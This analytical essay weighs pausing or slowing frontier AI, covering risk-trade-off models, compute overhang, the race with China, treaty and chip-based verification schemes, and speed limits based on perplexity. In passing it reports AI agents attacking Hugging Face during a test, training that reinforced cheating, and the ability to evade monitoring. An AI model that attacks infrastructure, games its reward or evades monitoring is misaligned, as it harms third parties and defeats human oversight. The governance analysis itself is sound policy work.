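AI may also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Economists usually value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore as bad for people as losing 6 per cent of their consumption. The 10 per cent gain is larger, so on these assumptions they should use the AI.

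As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further consumption. In Jones's model, they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds less satisfaction than the last, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", so the useful result is how easily the answer changes with the assumptions.

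A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it equals 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
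|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is 2 or more, the satisfaction people can get from wealth is limited, so even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. Longer life can justify more, because people are trading one chance of dying for another. In the model, halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people would accept more than a one-in-four chance of extinction for that.

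Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen life, because more is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 per cent to 91 per cent, because future generations would live longer too. The 91 per cent figure is a reason to be suspicious of the model. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though he acknowledges that many people see a difference.

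Jones's model covers whether to use AI, but the dispute is mostly about when to use it. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds the option of pausing. After a 2025 correction to its code, the extension shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom, who helped start the modern debate about superintelligence, is now more worried about waiting too long. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

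Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence that worked as intended could raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives a longer expected life whenever the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent. This threshold is far above Jones's mainly because Bostrom expects superintelligence to add many more years of life. If it extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the threshold under his formula would be 33 per cent.

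Developers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom's rule is to keep waiting as long as the reduction in risk from another year of research outweighs that year's ordinary deaths. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Under this rule, developers launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

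Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and research halves it every year. By this formula, people should wait about two and a half years and launch at a risk of 3.4 per cent. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they should wait about eight months and launch at nearly 19 per cent. If research is slower still, waiting reduces the risk so little that they should launch immediately.

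These waits are too short because Bostrom assumes too many people die during them. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. With 8.2 billion people, that would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real rate is lower because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. Putting the real rate into his formula lengthens the first wait from two and a half years to more than four, and the second from eight months to more than eleven years. His argument against waiting forever still holds, but his argument for hurrying is much weaker.

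The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can study it directly. He advises building the system quickly, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before putting it to full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Amodei's waiting period, which would begin once a new model exists, fits this advice better than a halt to training does. But a company might lose control of such a system before deciding to launch it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

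Haste would benefit some people more than others. In Bostrom's model, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculation, and in a preface to the online version he says a final verdict would have to include such factors. His own 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity if they lowered the risk of extinction. But including future people does not always lead to extreme caution. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Developers who valued only their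 own survival would take more risk.

### The jump when a pause ends

A pause on training large models would not stop chipmakers from improving their chips. Unused computing power, known as compute overhang, would build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. AI researcher Nora Belrose made this one of her main objections to a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023), written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI risk.

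The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If better algorithms also kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every nine months, the same training budget would be about 1.8 times as effective after a six-month pause and about 165,000 times as effective after ten years.

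After a pause, developers would catch up at most to where they would have been without one, but Belrose worries about how fast they would do it. If capabilities improve in small steps, people can find the faults in each model and use it to help check the next, but they would have little time to find faults if ten years of progress arrived in one. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps, and that progress would probably be gradual without a pause.

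Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a long pause that restricts only training and ends all at once, but a weak objection to a six-month pause. A government could also end a pause gradually by raising the limit on training compute in stages. Belrose accepts that this would help, but points out that the limit would still have to rise faster than computing power would have grown naturally. She also doubts that politicians would carry out such an orderly process.

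Her estimate assumes that people keep investing in chips during the pause. Companies build data centres partly because they expect to train better models, and they would probably build fewer if governments banned that training for ten years. But they would still want chips to run their existing models, and could switch many of those chips to training when the ban ended. A treaty could also limit chip production, but that would place a much greater burden on everyone who uses chips for something else.

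Existing models would keep improving during a pause. Belrose notes that they get better when cheaper hardware lets them try many answers and check their own work. She counts this against a pause because it means a pause would not fully stop progress. But these improvements would also give people time to get used to stronger AI, and make the jump in capabilities after the pause a little smaller. The slowdown Amodei proposes would leave a much smaller overhang than a ban, since companies would keep training throughout.

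### If only some developers stop

Politicians most often object that others would carry on. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk backed a slower pace, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that "won't happen".

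*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, asked why the companies needed the government at all, since they could slow down without its permission. He is right about a single company, and OpenAI did pause some of its training in August. His argument is weaker for several companies acting together, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. A company that slows down alone may also achieve little beyond losing its position, as the race models show.

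Belrose described how the same thing could happen between countries. If Western governments paused alone, the researchers who cared least about safety could work remotely for laboratories elsewhere. Other governments would see a chance to get ahead and invest more. Within the pausing countries, the most careful developers would stop. Others would avoid detection by using foreign data centres, or exploit loopholes, for instance by building a model small enough to escape the legal definition and training it more efficiently.

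Her critics thought a national pause could be a stopgap until governments agreed on something stronger. In an exchange under her essay, she replied that they could not assume such an agreement would follow. That is fair, but she cannot rule one out either, particularly if each side is racing mainly because it expects the other to.

Amodei accepts part of the argument about China, and Bauschard (2026) agrees with him in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If the United States stopped completely and China continued at the same speed, China would catch up in about seven months. If American companies worked at half speed instead, China would catch up in about fourteen months, when the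 American companies would have done only seven months' work. Either way, the United States could delay its work by only about seven months before losing its lead. That is less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a great difference.

The true figure could be higher, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to lengthen the lead, so he asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry attacked his essay (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chip controls give American companies more time to be careful, but they also make it harder to persuade China that the joint slowdown he also wants is not an attempt to hold it back.

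There is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A year later Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's September 2025 framework on AI safety lists loss of human control among the risks. But Belrose pointed out that the Chinese public is among the most optimistic in the world about AI. None of this shows that China would accept limits on its own companies, and Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) describes China as promoting cooperation while rejecting the idea that AI governance is a contest China must be kept from winning.

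Trump's slogan also assumes there is something to win. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model leads to military domination when factories, energy and allies matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he asks why we should assume the United States would still control it. A Chinese lead could still be harmful, but his questions show that the harm from losing a few months depends on what AI can do at the time. The delay would matter most when rushing was most dangerous.

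### Restrictions that outlast their purpose

A pause needs somebody with the power to enforce it, and that power may be hard to take back. Belrose opposes even a pause that every country joins, because she thinks the institutions needed to police it would make a permanent global tyranny too likely. She considers such a tyranny an existential catastrophe in itself.

Her fear is much more plausible for a long pause than for a short one. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model today, and their data centres are enormous. But if hardware keeps improving at the rate she cites, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $6 million in ten years and $400,000 in twenty, even without better algorithms. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of companies instead of a handful. Scott Alexander, summing up the 2023 debate, thought governments would eventually have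 to restrict ordinary computing more and more severely or accept that AI would happen, though he could imagine a pause delaying it by a few decades.

Governments already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without running police states. That comparison is a good one while frontier AI depends on rare and conspicuous equipment, but it weakens as the equipment gets cheaper. Doing nothing can also concentrate power, since a company or government that won the race to superintelligence might not need anyone's consent to rule.

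Bostrom compares several kinds of pause. A leading company could use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but Bostrom thinks the leads are now only a few months. A national moratorium could last longer, but if it exempted the armed forces, it would push the work into military programmes with less public scrutiny. A worldwide ban would close that loophole only if governments enforced it strictly, but then development could not continue anywhere if the ban lasted too long. If they enforced it loosely, the least cooperative states would carry on in secret.

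He also explains how a temporary pause might never end. The people who decide are seldom very old or very ill, so each year they may prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors have the same reasons to wait. Past pauses have had both outcomes. Scientists lifted most of their 1974 moratorium on genetic engineering experiments within about a year. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany put a three-month hold on its plans to extend the lives of its nuclear power stations. It closed the last of them in 2023.

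Legislators can reduce the risk of a pause becoming permanent by giving it an expiry date, so that extending it requires another vote. Supporters who demand proof of safety before a pause ends are asking for something closer to a permanent ban, because nobody knows how to provide that proof. Yudkowsky would accept that outcome, but people who want only a few years for research should be wary of demanding the same proof.

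Bostrom also lists a risk that arises even without a pause. If people call for one and no disaster follows, the public may ignore them next time. The March 2023 letter was a fair test of this, and it seems to have done little damage to the credibility of later calls. In July 2026, according to Stanciuc, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories asked the US government to develop the means to pace AI.

### Whether the danger is exaggerated

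These drawbacks matter more if there was never much danger to avoid. Belrose puts the burden of proof on supporters of a moratorium, since societies do not pause most new technologies. A LessWrong commenter on her essay replied that most technologies have practically no chance of causing a catastrophe, so the burden shifts once AI has a significant chance of causing one. Sceptics therefore have to show that the chance is small.

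Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, argues that language models cannot become superintelligent by getting bigger. He says they learn mainly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and ability to plan that people and animals have. In 2024 he wrote that somebody should find a hint of a design for AI smarter than a house cat before worrying about controlling AI smarter than people.

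Progress since then has weakened the strong form of this claim. AI models now write most of the leading AI companies' software, and the agents in the July attack divided the work among themselves, both of which require planning. LeCun may still be right that superintelligence needs some new idea, but AI systems can break into computers without fully understanding the physical world.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still build useful products and other organisations must change how they work, which leaves time to adapt. They favour making society more resilient over trying to stop the spread of AI, because they think trying to stop it would concentrate power.

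Amodei's remark that companies use only a small part of what AI can already do fits their view of adoption. So does the finding that, in later tests, ordinary safeguards greatly reduced the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure. But slow adoption by hospitals and law firms gives little protection against what happens inside an AI laboratory. OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind the July attack. AI companies are also among the quickest to adopt their own products, and they use them to develop the next ones.

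Belrose had a more technical reason for optimism. Engineers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. She argued that if a model secretly planned to kill somebody, training would almost surely make it less likely to do so, because the plan would not improve its score. This argument holds only if bad behaviour does not improve the score. In OpenAI's case, cheating did improve it, and training reinforced the cheating.

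In a post on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg argued that companies have good reason to align their agents because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also cited companies' "significant liability" for harm, and said every laboratory should move at the pace it needs to train its models safely. Meta had held back its agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer, and he pointed out that it had not first asked its rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe, but said that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

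The delay to Muse is evidence that a company can put safety before speed without a law or an agreement. But customers can reject only what they can see, and only after someone offers it to them, so they had no way to refuse the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue if humanity went extinct.

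Later that month, The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported Zuckerberg as saying that AI companies could pause development over safety concerns. He also wants companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. If every frontier developer did that, the part of AI development that most alarms Amodei would slow down considerably, but Zuckerberg proposed no way to check that they were doing it.

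## How a stop or a speed limit would be enforced

Zuckerberg is one of many people who have proposed restraint without a way to check it. Any scheme to stop or slow AI needs something to measure, someone to measure it, a consequence for breaking the limit, and a rule for lifting it. The 2023 pause letter was vague about all of these. Later proposals cover measurement in much more detail, but they include less about what happens when a company or country cheats.

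### A treaty that counts computation

The most detailed design for a stop comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. In November 2025 its staff published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions.

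The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. A compute limit can be applied before training starts because developers have to plan their computing power in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low because nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could still use existing models.

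Verification depends on the specialised chips that train large models, and would go roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. The coalition tracks every new chip from the factory, which is practical because very few companies make them.
3. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, keeps them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025.
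4. Inspectors with continuing access to the chips check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later do some of this work.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense if each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hidden group of 16 would then need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, although it could pass 10²² in about a week. The limit's weakness is that many such groups could work together. A hundred of them, linked over the internet, could in principle reach 10²⁴ in a week, though slow connections would make this much harder.

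Training is also becoming harder to tell from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers to questions for a program to score. An inspector who sees only how busy the chips are could mistake this for a company serving its customers.

### Better algorithms

Under a fixed limit on training compute, developers could still train more capable models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every nine months, a run of 10²⁴ operations six years from now would achieve what takes about 2.6 × 10²⁶ today.

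Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations, and often far less. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Biden's revoked order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same number. Depending on how regulators count later rounds of training, a rule with that threshold could miss some of the strongest models.

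Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, along with research that could defeat the verification methods. Officials would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This ban would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because a few people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a small computer. That is much harder to detect than a large data centre, which uses as much electricity as a town. The ban is also the part of the agreement that most resembles censorship, because a government would have to tell some computer scientists what they may not study.

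The agreement relies on export controls, sanctions and visa bans to respond to breaches. If those fail, the coalition would disrupt the offender's AI project, possibly through sabotage or force. That threat is credible against a small country but hardly against the United States or China, either of which could wreck the agreement by leaving it.

Scher and colleagues believe the scheme would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they admit that the political will did not exist. They also accept that the scheme would give up America's lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They estimate that a pause by America and China would last perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries.

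### Limits built into the chips

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves blocked forbidden training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls such a mechanism a "pause button". Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, is one of the paper's eight authors.

Several proposals would enforce a stop or speed limit by controlling AI chips. A chip could stop after a set number of operations, or need a fresh licence at intervals to keep working. Manufacturers could allow each chip to connect only to a fixed group of others, which would prevent anyone from assembling a huge cluster. A register would record who owned each chip, sellers would have to check their customers' identities, and governments would control exports and production.

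Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it before paying wages, and auditors later look for fraud. A chip that will not exceed its limit works like withholding, because it prevents most violations before an inspector has to find them. Auditors would still be needed because somebody will try to modify the chips.

The main practical problem is time. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready, and companies have already bought millions of chips without it. A button designed now would control only chips made later. Governments would still have to find and inspect the older chips until the new ones outnumbered them.

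They also deal with better algorithms differently. An expert panel would test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one while using less computing power. If developers learned to match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using half as many, the panel could halve the limit. This keeps the rule up to date without banning research. But the limit can only go down, so regulators would eventually have to monitor the much smaller computers that worried Belrose.

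### How a stop would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at eight arms control and environmental agreements for guidance on how a treaty limiting frontier AI should end. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly dealt with a country that wanted to leave early.

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes that governments would raise the limit on training compute in stages. He compares several rules for deciding when:

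- A fixed date is easy for everyone to verify, and many treaties have used one. But it has no connection with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final months preparing to race.
- A council of experts could judge the risk directly. Scher and colleagues want something similar, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Governments might reject the council's verdict, though, particularly if they care more about unemployment or military power than the experts do.
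- A list of unsolved technical problems would be more precise. Companies would then have a strong incentive to solve the problems on the list, even if this did little to make AI safe.

Finke recommends a compromise. The treaty would set a fixed period and create a new organisation at the start to work out, during that period, the conditions for raising the limit. Governments could then sign before they agree on what counts as safe, but they would still have to agree later, when companies and armies may be impatient.

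Countries could also leave the treaty in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. A member that planned to cheat could also finish its preparations in secret, give notice and begin training four months later, when the treaty no longer bound it.

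Any exit clause makes governments more willing to sign a treaty, but each then has to worry that the other will leave first. In a trust dilemma, that worry can be enough to restart the race.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have ended a pause in an orderly way at least once. In July 1974, eleven American researchers led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They were mainly worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from tumour viruses.

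In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on these precautions.

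The moratorium had no inspectors, and as far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere respected it. It covered a few kinds of experiment that any biologist could recognise in advance. The researchers also knew each other and gained little from an experiment they could not publish. A frontier AI company can make billions of dollars from work it never publishes, so its rivals have much less reason to trust its word.

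The way the moratorium ended is easier to copy. Berg and his colleagues called for an international meeting in the same letter that announced the pause. The people at that meeting could replace the pause by agreeing on which precautions suited which experiments, without having to prove that the research was safe. An AI pause with a date for such a meeting would be less likely to last for decades, although nobody yet knows what precaution in AI would be equivalent to using weakened bacteria.

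### Amodei's three steps

A slowdown is harder to check than a stop, where finding a forbidden training run is enough to establish a breach. Under a slowdown, an inspector has to judge whether a permitted run went too fast or with too little care, and that requires someone inside the company.

Amodei's September 2026 plan therefore starts with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

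Amodei's second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. His third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He does not insist on this order. In his November essay, he welcomed White House moves towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start on the third step.

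Besides having access, an evaluator has to know whom to tell, and somebody has to act on the warning. OpenAI's own staff had seen the agents' message board well before the attack on Hugging Face, but that access did not prevent the attack.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can presumably dismiss an evaluator it has invited in. Even legal powers may not be enough. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 outstanding warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors when it failed in March 2023. The evaluators Amodei describes resemble the referee Musk proposed at Bletchley, though with much better access. They verify, report and assess, but Amodei does not give them authority to stop a training run.

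### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. SB 53 already covers part of the first principle. Making evaluators compulsory would remove the main weakness of the voluntary version, which is that a company can send them away when they become inconvenient.

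Amodei's speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could be used to help improve later ones. An advantage of this rule is that enforcers could check it by measuring time, without estimating how dangerous the model is. An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems could see when a model was finished and when researchers started using it.

Such a law would be hard to enforce because its terms are hard to define. Companies update models continually, so the law would have to specify when an updated model becomes a new one. Otherwise a company could avoid the limit by improving its old model in small steps. The law would also need to define what counts as using a model to improve later ones. An engineer who asks the new model to design a training method is clearly doing this, but one who asks it to fix a slow database may be speeding up the same research.

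Anthropic is observing its own 14-day wait and delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These commitments are a useful trial of whether a company can tell which uses are covered. They provide little evidence about enforcement, because Anthropic can change the rule whenever it likes.

Amodei also wants companies that break the rules, or follow them carelessly, to remain open to lawsuits. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with a federal AI law should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. With both in place, companies could face consequences for breaches without a federal agency having to act, although a court can award damages only after somebody has been harmed.

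### A ceiling on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would instead base its limit on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are on text it has not seen. A model learns to predict the next fragment of text during pretraining, before it learns to answer questions.

Suppose a model predicts three fragments and gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The product of these is 0.05, and the cube root of that is 0.37, the model's typical probability for a correct fragment. Its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.37, or 2.7, as if it were choosing at random among 2.7 fragments each time. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.00 here. A better model that gave the same fragments probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.35 would have a perplexity of 2.1 and a loss of 0.75.

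OpenAI's models cover about the same range. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. He wants companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

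A limit on loss partly solves the problem of better algorithms. If a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the model's loss falls and the company reaches the limit sooner, even if it uses the same amount of compute. Pachocki also proposes ending each limit when progress in safety reaches a milestone, rather than on a fixed date, though he has not yet specified the milestone.

Perplexity is easier to manipulate than it looks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, yet its perplexity would be infinite if it gave every fragment containing a Z a probability of zero. A very small probability would also work. If one test fragment in fifty contained the letter, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gave each of those a probability of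 one in a million, its loss would rise to about 1.02, which is worse than GPT-3.5's.

An auditor who could read the training code and data would probably catch that trick, but some are less obvious. Companies can split text into fragments differently or train on tasks besides prediction, sometimes for good reasons. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help if a reasonable third party supervised it, but they note that Pachocki does not name one. Altman and Brockman did not name an outside verifier either in their essay of 30 November, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

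### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with figures from his own company. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Companies can change the loss by choosing different training methods and test formats. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

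Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples from OpenAI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

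OpenAI's history supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If companies had agreed in March 2023 not to train models to a loss much below GPT-4's, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made in those years. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.2, so such a limit would restrict companies more now.

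Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure how much a limit would slow AI progress. It studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. A dangerous ability 12 months away would then be about 23 months away, or anywhere from 16 to 34 given the uncertainty in his estimate.

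Eleven extra months would be close to the year that Amodei hopes for. But Ivanov describes halving as the most that a limit could achieve, and he doubts that results from open models necessarily carry over. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else. Anthropic also warned that companies could use the time to find better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). They would then have a stock of unused ideas when the limit rose, much like the unused chips in a compute overhang.

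Kaplan prefers several measures together. According to oaoage, they include general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He has the stronger case about what to measure, because the last two are much closer to what people fear. But they are harder to define, and a company could dispute its score for months. Loss, by contrast, is a single number that a company cannot easily dispute once an auditor has computed it.

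Outsiders cannot yet compare the losses of different companies' models. Each company tests its models on its own private computer code, to be sure the models have not seen it before, so a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic does not mean the same thing as a loss of 0.80 at OpenAI. Every version of the proposal needs a shared test, which Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could build fairly easily. The project would be small and cheap.

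### What binds whom

Most of these schemes bind only those who choose to take part. In early December 2026, the main American measures and proposals compared as follows:

| Measure | Who it would bind | What it would restrict | If someone breaks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | Nothing about speed; it calls for controls and audits | No legal penalty | Signed 29 September |
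| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Using a new model to improve later ones | No legal penalty | An experiment |
| Perplexity limits | Companies that adopt them | Pretraining past a set loss | Nothing specified | A proposal |
| Sanders's bill | Data centre builders in the United States | New AI data centres | Penalties under federal law | Not passed |
| Suit by Public Citizen and others | Five AI companies | Developing more advanced models | Contempt of court, if a judge orders a halt | Filed 12 November |

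The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has the widest support. Mascellino describes four layers of supervision. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

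This arrangement is sensible, and it covers models in training, which the July attack showed to be necessary. But the directors at the top belong to the company they supervise, and the accord contains no call for anybody to slow down. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Mowshowitz reports that Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under that heading, so companies could still use the accord to negotiate a limit.

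Antitrust law would complicate that negotiation. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to delay better products looks much like one. The companies' good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

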